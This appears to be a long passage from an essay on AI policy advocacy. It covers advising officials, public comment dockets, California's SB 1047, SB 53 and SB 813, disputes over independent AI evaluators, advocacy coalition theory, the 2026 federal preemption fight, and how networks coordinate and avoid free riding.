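If this goes well, the official may come to treat the visitor as an adviser and call weeks or months later with a question closer to the visitor's real interest. While helping with a reporting framework that the G7 had started for AI companies, CeSIA got questions added about whistleblower protection and about the level at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. The co-founder considers this a result that outsiders will be able to check.

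Under the subsidy theory, helping an official with an unrelated subject does little for the visitor at first, because the official spends all the time saved on other priorities. The visitor is trying to build trust and hopes to use it later. But a rival may be doing the same, and the official may move to another job before the question that matters to the visitor comes up.

The sceptic in French AI policy who doubted CeSIA's results also objected to this method, because an adviser who wants to keep being invited has a reason to avoid raising anything awkward and could end up slowing action on AI risk. The sceptic wants advisers to say openly what they think and explain why, so that officials trust them for being right. The co-founder partly agrees, and says that an adviser who never gets round to explaining the risks may become a sycophant.

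CeSIA's co-founder uses citations of its recommendations in official documents as a main measure of progress. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has objected that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so the count may rise as advisers adapt to them. Advisers could guard against this by writing down, before a series of meetings, the two or three unwelcome points they intend to make, and having a colleague ask afterwards whether they made them.

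### Public comments

American federal agencies also take advice in writing. Before issuing most binding rules, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider what it receives. It keeps the proposal and the comments in a public file called a docket. Agencies also open dockets for general requests for information.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They started with more than 13,000 comments and removed short ones, which came mostly from individuals, and near-identical ones from mass campaigns. They used AI models to find every source cited in the remaining comments, and compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

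Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did.

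The low number of citations in companies' comments is weak evidence that the comments have little influence. Companies can provide unpublished information, such as how often their own safeguards fail, without citing anything. They also have other ways of reaching officials, as Tran and colleagues point out.

More than half of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Self-citation did not differ reliably between businesses and other commenters. However, 38 organisations, including think tanks and universities as well as companies, accounted for 55 per cent of it. An official who reads six comments citing a dozen reports might mistake them for a dozen independent findings when several come from the commenters themselves.

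About 42 per cent of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. AI researchers routinely publish this way, and a regulator that waited for journals could be a year or more out of date. But relying on preprints means that an agency with few specialists has to judge much of the research itself.

Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues conclude that these groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options presented to officials. Their data don't establish this. A group can cite 50 sources that all support one policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments recommended. They also could not measure whether any comment affected what an agency did.

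#### When agencies change a rule

Alexander Love examined how agencies handled comments on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies want a record that will stand up in court, so they show they have considered the objections while keeping the policy they prefer.

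*When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, uses a different measure. For rules with a large economic impact, it finds that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to alter the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied at length to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response.

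The two studies agree that a mention in the final rule is a poor sign of a comment's influence, and that agencies do sometimes change the text in response to comments. Someone with one afternoon to comment on an AI rule should probably pick an ambiguous definition, give an example of the problem it would cause, and suggest replacement wording. An agency is more likely to answer a general argument against the rule without changing the text.

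### From SB 1047 to SB 53

A network can shape a law most directly by supplying draft text, but everyone who has to approve the text can ask for changes. Two California bills show how extensive those changes can be.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that propose or promote it, and they often help draft it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as an attack causing mass casualties.

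In July, Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several of them in August. The revised bill no longer set up a state office for advanced models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI and Meta still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

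Newsom chose his own advisers: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group's final report, in June 2025, supported more openness from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment, but did not endorse any bill. Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and in July he expanded it to include much of what the report recommended. Anthropic endorsed it in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

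| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
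| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 kept the subject of SB 1047 but mostly replaced its limits on developers with requirements that they tell the public and the state what they are doing. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 probably did more than any adviser to cause this change, because Wiener needed Newsom's signature on the new bill. The advisers' report then gave Wiener a set of measures from people Newsom had picked, which would have made a second veto more awkward. The original sponsors' draft also mattered because it had put catastrophic risk on the agenda in Sacramento and shown which provisions would meet the most resistance.

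Outside assessment is the clearest example of advice that the final bill left out. The governor's group supported it, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

### The dispute over who may evaluate AI models

Another California bill, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, also dealt with audits. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored it, AI safety groups supported it and tech trade associations opposed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators dated 1 July, quotes at length from Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluators. Anthropic wanted the law to require evaluation by outsiders who had no financial interest in the developer and were largely free to publish their findings. Its definition of independence thus reached the committee that was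 amending the bill.

The version in that analysis would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. It would also have given the title "independent verification organisation" to auditors able to judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the two levels of standard. An existing state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can earn the title, after consulting working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire an auditor with the title. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final one by 37 to 0.

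Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a bill that creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country. The committee's analysis quoted Anthropic, but SB 813 is much weaker than the company's proposal and does not create the compulsory scheme it wanted.

Money is the hardest part of defining independence. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI gave METR free access to its models to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that METR used about $400,000 worth. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A sceptic could fairly ask whether an evaluator would be as tough on a company whose help it may need again. But testing advanced models is expensive, and a small nonprofit may have no other way to pay for it.

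California lets an evaluator charge the company market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The evaluator must also manage its conflicts of interest and report changes in its funding. Companies, nonprofits and universities can all apply.

Some people working on federal bills apparently want stricter rules. ethanelasky heard three possible conditions for evaluators that the federal government would license:

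- they must be for-profit companies;
- they must wait for a set period before hiring anyone who has left a leading AI company;
- they must not take money from funders with ties to those companies.

The third condition might exclude any group funded by the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, because the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In ethanelasky's view, the conditions could exclude METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, which are among the best-known evaluators, and let AI companies avoid the toughest examiners by choosing a licensed alternative.

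This account comes from one person with a clear preference, who heard the conditions in private conversations and could not publish a draft. The conditions may never appear in a bill, but the reasons for them are easy to see. A waiting period would stop an engineer from leaving a company one month and judging its models the next, though it would also keep out many of the people who understand those models best. The for-profit rule is harder to defend as a way to protect independence, because a company that sells evaluations has a strong interest in keeping its customers happy.

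If a group campaigns for "independent evaluation", Congress could therefore adopt the phrase but define it in a way that disqualifies the evaluators the group had in mind. To prevent that, somebody has to read each draft and suggest wording while the staff are still writing. ethanelasky recommends that people in AI safety write a half-page to three-page memo to the aide who handles technology in their own representative's office, and estimates that the whole task takes several hours.

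In Massachusetts, a much smaller group of three senators and three representatives will settle the wording. Since 30 July, they have been trying to reconcile the Senate and House versions of an economic development bill. The Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version does not cover advanced AI. Senator Finegold, one of the six negotiators, sponsored the AI provisions. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass an agreed text by 5 January 2027, when the session ends.

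## Building a coalition, and what studies of coalitions show

A well-worded bill still needs votes. Even the six negotiators in Massachusetts need majorities in both chambers to pass whatever they agree on. Few networks can win that many votes alone, so their members look for allies, including people they disagree with on other subjects.

The best-developed theory of who joins whom is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier set out in 1988 in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*. Sabatier wanted to explain how policy on one subject changes over a decade or more, and what expert analysis contributes. In his theory, members of a policy subsystem usually form two to five coalitions, and each tries to turn its beliefs into policy before its opponents do.

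### Three layers of belief

Sabatier and Weible (2007), in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process*, sort beliefs by how much they cover and how hard they are to change. The examples here are invented.

| Layer | What it covers | Example from AI policy | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Basic values that apply to every subject, such as liberty, equality and the role of government | "Government should leave businesses alone unless they harm someone" | Hardly ever, since most people form these values in childhood |
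| Policy core | Those values applied to a whole subsystem: how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should have authority | "Developers should not be the only judges of whether their models are safe" | Rarely |
| Secondary | The details of one programme, place or rule | "Companies should report incidents within 72 hours" | More easily, because it takes less evidence and fewer people |

Shared policy core beliefs bind a coalition together, but its members do not need the same deep values. For example, some conservatives who generally prefer markets support substantial regulation of water pollution because they think markets fail there. Opponents can also agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, people who wanted to develop land and people who wanted to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

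Partial agreement can leave a coalition divided. Commercial and recreational fishers in California both opposed new marine protected areas, but they disagreed about what was causing the problem and tended to work in separate groups. A network choosing allies would therefore benefit from asking what they think causes the problem and who should have authority over it, because agreement on a single clause may not outlast the next draft.

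### Why coalitions hold together

People with the same beliefs don't automatically work together. Everyone who wants a law benefits if it passes, even if they did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Edella Schlager raised this objection to the framework in 1995.

Sabatier and Weible give three reasons why coalitions form anyway. Members trust one another and are willing to share the burden fairly, which makes cooperation easy. They can also cooperate loosely, by watching what an ally does and adjusting their own actions to complement it. Finally, they exaggerate how much they would lose if the other side won.

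Members of a coalition come to see their opponents as less trustworthy, more malicious and more powerful than they probably are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". This happens because people feel losses more strongly than gains, so they remember defeats better than victories. They also interpret new information through what they already believe, so two coalitions can read the same report differently, and each may conclude that the other is being dishonest. Members then spend more time with allies and less with opponents, which leaves them fewer chances to find out they were wrong.

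Both sides of the AI debate can find evidence for this view of the other. An opponent of regulation may remember how much rival super PACs spent on the 2026 elections, and a supporter may remember how much companies spent on lobbying. Someone who remembers only one of these will overestimate the other side.

The evidence that shared beliefs hold coalitions together is fairly good. Weible asked people involved in the California dispute whom they tried to coordinate with, and found that they clustered by policy core beliefs, which predicted cooperation better than perceptions of who was powerful. Other studies found exceptions. In a dispute over offshore oil leases, self-interest mattered more to organisations with money at stake than to those with an ideological cause. Daniel Nohrstedt found that some participants traded away policy core beliefs for party unity and votes.

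When Sabatier and Weible wrote in 2007, nobody had tested their three answers to Schlager. In *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) began with more than 700 articles and analysed 45 documents on what makes coalition members coordinate. They concluded that shared beliefs remain essential but are only part of the explanation, and also stressed trust and access to resources. In Germany's new field of hydrogen policy, for instance, trust and people's industries affected which coalitions developed.

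### Four pathways to policy change

Sabatier originally thought that coalitions almost never gave up their policy core beliefs voluntarily, so a major change of policy had to start outside the subsystem. Later versions allow for four pathways:

- **An outside shock**, such as a recession or a change of government, moves money, attention or authority from one coalition to another. The Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan.
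- **An event inside the subsystem** exposes a failure by its own members. The Santa Barbara oil spill was a disaster of this kind for petroleum policy.
- **Learning** from evidence or experience gradually changes what people think, mostly about secondary matters. It can take ten years or more.
- **A negotiated agreement** settles a dispute between rival coalitions. This is more likely in a "hurting stalemate", when every side finds the present situation unacceptable and has no other venue to try.

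Researchers also recognise a fifth pathway, in which a higher authority imposes a change. A national legislature might overrule a state, for example.

The main hypothesis is that major change requires at least one of the four pathways, but that a pathway does not always lead to major change. Like Kingdon's account of policy windows, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because almost any decade contains an election, a recession or some new research.

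### What the reviews found

Researchers have used the framework widely. *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications from nearly 20 years. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed another 161 from 2007 to 2014, by more than 130 first authors in 25 countries. Environment and energy were the most common subjects, and qualitative methods the most common approach. This wide use shows that the framework is useful for organising research on many subjects, but not that its explanations are right.

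*Policy Change* (2017) provided a more direct check by analysing 148 policy processes in 67 articles. The counts that follow come from anonymous study notes on the article, Knowt's *Policy Change*. Policy changed in 131 cases and stayed the same in 17. Researchers reported several pathways in 71 of the 131 changes (54 per cent), a single pathway in 52 and none in eight.

The percentages below are calculated from those counts. One case can appear in several rows.

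| Pathway | Policy changed (131 cases) | Policy stayed the same (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 78 (60%) | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 2 (12%) |
| Imposed by a higher authority | 20 (15%) | 0 |
| Event inside the subsystem | 13 (10%) | 1 (6%) |

Outside events were just as common when policy stayed the same as when it changed. This fits the hypothesis that a shock is not enough, but it also means that a shock alone did not help predict whether policy would change. Negotiated agreements look more promising, but there were only 17 cases without change, so two or three more could alter the comparison. Coalitions that reach an agreement have also usually come close to changing the policy already.

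Sabatier and his colleague Hank Jenkins-Smith also expected outside events to accompany major changes and learning to accompany minor ones. Outside events appeared in 18 of the 28 major changes (64 per cent), and learning in 12 of the 20 minor ones (60 per cent). Knowt treats this as support, but the shares for all changes were only slightly lower, at 60 per cent for outside events and 56 per cent for learning. The original researchers had not classified the other 83 changes as major or minor.

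The evidence for hurting stalemates is also thin. Researchers reported a stalemate in only 12 of the 41 cases with a negotiated agreement, and a policy broker in 12. Coalitions may be able to settle without either, or the researchers may not have looked for them. Policy change most often involved a weaker coalition mobilising, which happened in 81 of the 131 cases.

Most of this research consists of case studies in which the researcher typically picks a policy because it changed, then looks back for the cause. Many of these studies also fail to establish the order of events, so readers cannot tell whether learning led to an agreement or followed it. Some of the framework's categories overlap. Public opinion, for example, can count as both an outside event and a resource that a coalition uses. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) updates the research with eleven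 more case studies. A harder test would be to choose subsystems before anyone knew the outcome, then compare those where policy changed with those where it did not.

### Whether broad coalitions do better

Coalitions have more reason to include outsiders where a country's institutions require wide agreement. American bills can be blocked at many points, so their supporters often need votes from both parties. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass bills without its opponents' votes. Three studies outside the framework tested whether size, agreement or diversity helps coalitions.

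David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee studied coalitions that lobbied American federal agencies over new rules. For a 2012 article, they surveyed organisations that had taken part and examined how the rules changed. Agencies were more likely to make changes when a coalition's members agreed with one another and when the coalition was larger.

In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk compared lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five western European countries. Uniting different types of group, such as businesses and citizens' organisations, helped coalitions on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but not on quieter ones. A politician who expects a public argument has more use for evidence of wide support than one settling a technical detail that few people will notice.

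Geoffrey Lorenz studied an earlier stage, when congressional committees choose the few bills they will consider. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Lorenz used records of which organisations had taken positions on several thousand bills. Committees were more likely to consider a bill whose supporters came from a wider range of industries and causes. Lorenz did not find the same pattern for the number of supporters or their campaign contributions.

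Findings on coalition size differ, perhaps because agencies and committees needed to know different things. An agency deciding whether a rule is workable may learn something from each additional organisation that has to comply with it. A committee chair wants to know whether a bill could pass, and a twentieth endorsement from the same industry adds little to the first.

In all three studies, organisations chose which coalitions to join. A bill with obvious appeal attracts many kinds of supporter and might have done well without them. The findings give good reason to expect a broad coalition to help on a contested public issue, but they do not show how much difference recruiting one more ally would make.

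Adding members can also make a coalition's demands vaguer. Suppose three groups want a law on reporting AI incidents. A safety institute will accept any deadline up to 15 days, a trade union will accept up to seven, and an association of small developers insists on at least three. They can agree on anything from three to seven days. Then a group representing hospitals joins and will not accept more than 24 hours. No deadline now suits everyone, so the joint letter asks for "prompt" reporting and omits a specific deadline, the one detail that would have bound a company.

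"Pacing the Frontier" made a similar trade by using cautious wording. Negotiating a statement also takes time, which a coalition may not have if a committee votes next week. Members can lose their own supporters by appearing beside an unpopular ally. If members share only a secondary belief, an opponent can meet one member's demand and leave the rest without a majority.

Groups can sometimes avoid these drawbacks by writing separately. If four groups each send a letter supporting the same clause for a different reason, they could show an official that support is broad without having to endorse each other's reasons.

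### AI coalitions in America and China

Researchers have started to apply the framework to AI. A study co-written by Müller-Perron (2025) identified two competing coalitions in the United States under President Biden. "Innovation regulationists" took a libertarian view and wanted minimal regulation, while "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The study concluded that the innovation regulationists had steered the country towards limited regulation.

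The outcome fits that conclusion, but it could have other explanations. Congress often fails to pass laws on new subjects, even when no organised campaign opposes them. To credit the coalition, one would need evidence that particular officials were ready to support binding rules and changed their minds.

*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), a study of China, applied discourse network analysis to news reports from 2013 to 2023. Researchers using this method record who expresses which position and link those who express the same one. Before 2017, when the emphasis was on the domestic economy, companies and other non-governmental groups played an important part in forming the national AI plan. As central and local government became more involved, the dominant coalition's aim shifted from upgrading industry to leading global AI governance in competition with the United States.

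This method captures what people say publicly, and two organisations can say the same thing without coordinating. Public statements are harder to interpret in China, where the state controls much of the press. A company quoted in support of the government's aims may share them, or may have decided it was unwise to disagree.

AI policy in the United States began with less conflict than either study might suggest. To find out why, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They also traced debates over AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. Both the answers and the debates showed support across party lines, even for some kinds of regulation.

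One reason was that AI did not yet have settled coalitions. Supporters of a bill could choose which existing policy area to attach it to, a strategy that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, a bill about insurers' pricing algorithms could go to people who work on insurance and avoid the parties' long-running arguments about policing. Supporters also proposed flexible rules and relied on academics whom both parties found credible.

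The opportunities narrowed as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions. Lobbying became more coordinated, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures began to argue over stronger ones. Jacobson and colleagues looked only at laws that passed, so they cannot say whether supporters of failed bills used the same methods. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it. Still, Jacobson and colleagues' account helps explain why someone who wants support from both parties might propose a narrow bill on a subject that draws little attention.

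### The six factions of 2026

By 2026 the divisions were clearer, though they did not follow party lines exactly. The six factions in Gage's guide differ in what they think is wrong and in how they work:

| Faction | Main beliefs or role |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance. Regulation protects established companies and helps China, so one federal law should override the states |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic. Leading companies need binding rules now, with support from both parties |
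| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI. Democrats should stand up to the industry and make its political money toxic |
| AI Ethics | Its members concentrate on bias and discrimination. They have influence but spent nothing on the elections |
| MAGA Populists | Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies. Many oppose data centres |
| Pragmatists | They work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns |

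Not all of these factions are advocacy coalitions, because people can share a belief without coordinating. Their alliances also vary by issue. AI Populists and MAGA Populists both oppose the Tech Right over data centres, though they want different parties to govern. AI Safety and the AI Populists both want to restrain AI companies, but Anthropic, one of those companies, is the largest donor to AI Safety's election network. AI Populists who think the problem is corporate control therefore have reason to distrust AI Safety.

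Descriptions of a group can also mislead. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Alliance for a Better Future as a nonprofit fighting for online protections for children. Gage calls it a pro-AI group that backs Republicans and lists it as an ally of the Tech Right. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a group can favour rapid development and still want age checks on chatbots. A potential partner would need to ask which aim the group would give up first.

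### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws has tested these alliances repeatedly. According to Stanford researchers cited by The Markup (2025), 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans advanced a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would have threatened 20 laws and 30 proposals in California alone.

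| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Stalled in the courts by June 2026 |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to act | Not binding |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Its sponsors rewrote part of it as a narrower bill |
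| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill | Went to House committees |
| September 2026 | Senate talks on a bill that would override state laws | No law by early December |

#### The coalition against a moratorium

The first defeat was less one-sided than the 99 to 1 vote makes it look. Republicans had a slim majority in the Senate and Democrats were united against the moratorium, so a few Republican dissenters were enough to defeat it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had briefly agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for subjects such as child safety, but withdrew her support. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

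The proposal's opponents had different reasons. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, celebrated the result with the words "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". Many Democrats wanted to protect laws their states had already passed. The two groups agreed that states should keep their authority, but not necessarily on how states should use it. That was enough because they only had to stop a proposal, not write one together.

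Supporters of a moratorium included President Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2025). A technology trade association estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Much of the projected saving depended on an AI boom raising tax revenue, and the association's members had an interest in the result.

In late 2025 technology companies and the White House's AI adviser tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Representative Matsui's office (2025) released a letter to congressional leaders opposing the attempt. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, then said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Axios called the failed attempt the White House's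 second major defeat of the year on AI policy in Congress (*What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025).

#### From an executive order to an offer

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In the December order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws, according to Fortune (2026). The administration said it would not target laws against fraud or laws to protect consumers and children.

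This attempt to impose change from above depended on judges striking down laws or states giving in over money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported in June that the effort had stalled in the courts. Democratic senators had introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Senator Chris Murphy's office.

The White House framework of 20 March 2026 left much of the content of a national standard undecided, so supporters of preemption had something to trade. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, told Mitchell that child protections were the only way to win child-safety groups' support for preemption. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a socially conservative group, was willing to bargain and wanted age checks for adult websites and app stores.

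Such a trade could divide the coalition that had defeated the moratorium. A group concerned mainly with children might accept less state power to regulate AI in return for federal age checks, but a group that relied on state laws about catastrophic risk or discrimination would gain nothing.

The debate shifted again in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. By June, Trump had signed an order asking some companies to let the government review their most advanced models for 30 days before release. Anthropic belongs to the AI policy subsystem, so the announcement was an inside event, although an analyst who counted only government and advocacy groups as part of the subsystem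 could call it an outside shock.

#### The House and Senate bills

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated what happened once a model was in use, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

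On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop preemption from the plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock thought it was the best federal plan yet for advanced AI, but that its preemption was so broad that the plan would do more harm than good.

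Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting reactions, then narrowed the preemption and tightened the rules on audits and incident reports. On 23 July they introduced the revised draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft in June, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

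The sponsors gave up some of what preemption's supporters wanted and won over a former opponent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the sponsors had learned that the first version was badly designed, bargained for support, or done both. The bill had not moved beyond its House committees by early September.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a different exchange. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would override state laws. In return, developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still thought the bill was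 the most likely route to action that year.

#### Which pathway fits

Negotiated agreement is the closest fit, though nobody has reached one. Supporters of preemption have lost twice in Congress and made little progress in court, so they have few alternatives to a bargain. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) accepts that preemption will need support from both parties.

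Their opponents are under less pressure. A group that wants strong state laws can keep campaigning in California or Illinois while Congress argues, so the present situation may suit it well enough, whereas a hurting stalemate must hurt both sides. Groups that want the federal government to test advanced models or block their release are under more pressure, because no state can do that for the whole country. These groups have the most to gain from a deal, and Mythos and the Hugging Face breach made their case more urgent.

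In the framework's terms, policy has so far stayed the same. States can still regulate AI, despite an election outside the subsystem, alarming events within it and much negotiation. Studies of the framework seldom include cases in which policy did not change. If Congress passes a law in 2027, a later researcher could easily name Mythos as the cause and overlook the months in which it led to no law.

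Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). In June, Axios predicted that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework, not necessarily from Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Supporters of preemption may therefore have to bargain over a text that Democrats wrote, although Trump could still veto the result.

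## Coordinating people who do not answer to one another

If Congress takes up an AI law in 2027, the people who want one will be spread across dozens of organisations, and nobody will be able to give them all orders. A company can tell its lobbyists what to say, but researchers, campaigners and donors from different organisations have to agree on a plan, and anyone who dislikes it can ignore it.

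Members of a network need to coordinate what they ask for, when they act, who speaks to whom, and what stays private. Suppose several groups support a law on reporting AI incidents. If they ask for different deadlines, a busy aide may decide that the experts disagree and leave the deadline out. One group might publish a letter attacking a committee chair on the morning an ally is due to meet the chair. Three groups may email the same aide while nobody contacts the lawyer drafting the clause. If one group posts a draft that an aide shared in confidence, the aide may stop sharing drafts with all of them.

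Keeping discussions private also has a drawback. Many policy meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Under this rule, ethanelasky could warn readers about draft conditions that might exclude leading AI evaluators, but could not tell them who had described the conditions. Readers had a chance to object but did not know which office to contact.

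### Free riding

Even when everyone agrees on a plan, each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem, known as free riding, famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965.

Suppose ten researchers each value a law on incident reporting at 100 hours of their own time. Any of them can spend ten hours briefing legislators, which raises the chance of the law passing by two percentage points. A researcher who does so gains the equivalent of two hours and gives up ten. But the other nine also gain two hours each, so the group as a whole comes out ten hours ahead. This table shows one researcher's net gain, in hours:

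| | This researcher helps | This researcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine help | 10 | 18 |
| Nobody else helps | −8 | 0 |

Each researcher is eight hours better off doing nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody helps, and each misses out on the ten hours they would have gained by working together.

Repeated contact can change this. Suppose the group stops cooperating for good once anyone shirks. A researcher who does nothing in this campaign gains 18 hours now and nothing later, while one who keeps helping gains 10 hours in every campaign. Helping is then the better choice if the chance of another campaign after each one is at least 44 per cent.

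When one member is lazy, real groups are more likely to stop introducing that person to officials or sharing news of a coming amendment than to abandon the cause. This works only if people notice who did the work, which is easier among ten colleagues than among a thousand subscribers to a mailing list. Olson also argued that members of small groups each get a larger share of the benefit. That applies to a benefit they divide, such as a subsidy, but not to a reporting law, which protects each person equally well no matter how many others it protects.

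A network can also pay people to do the work, or make it easier for volunteers. ControlAI employs staff who brief lawmakers full time, and its website lets supporters message their representatives. In its annual impact report, ControlAI (2026) counted more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States, few of whom would have spent ten hours preparing a briefing.

### Insider and outsider work

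Insider work means advising officials privately, and outsider work means pressuring them through the press, voters and public statements. An insider can point out a flaw in a minister's draft without embarrassing anyone, but usually has to stick to measures the minister could adopt soon. An outsider can tell a newspaper that advanced AI might cause human extinction and criticise the minister by name. One person can rarely do both well, so allies often divide the work.

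In 2026, CeSIA's co-founder made the case for insider work and compared it with ControlAI's public campaign. The best argument is that some useful measures, such as incident reporting, could pass now if somebody explained them to the few officials responsible. Campaigners who ask only for a ban may miss these chances. Events may also raise awareness faster than campaigners can. The co-founder thinks Anthropic's Mythos model did more to alert officials than any open letter had, and that alarmed officials need to know what to do. The co-founder concedes, however, that Mythos made officials worry about cyberattacks but not about biological weapons or losing control of AI.

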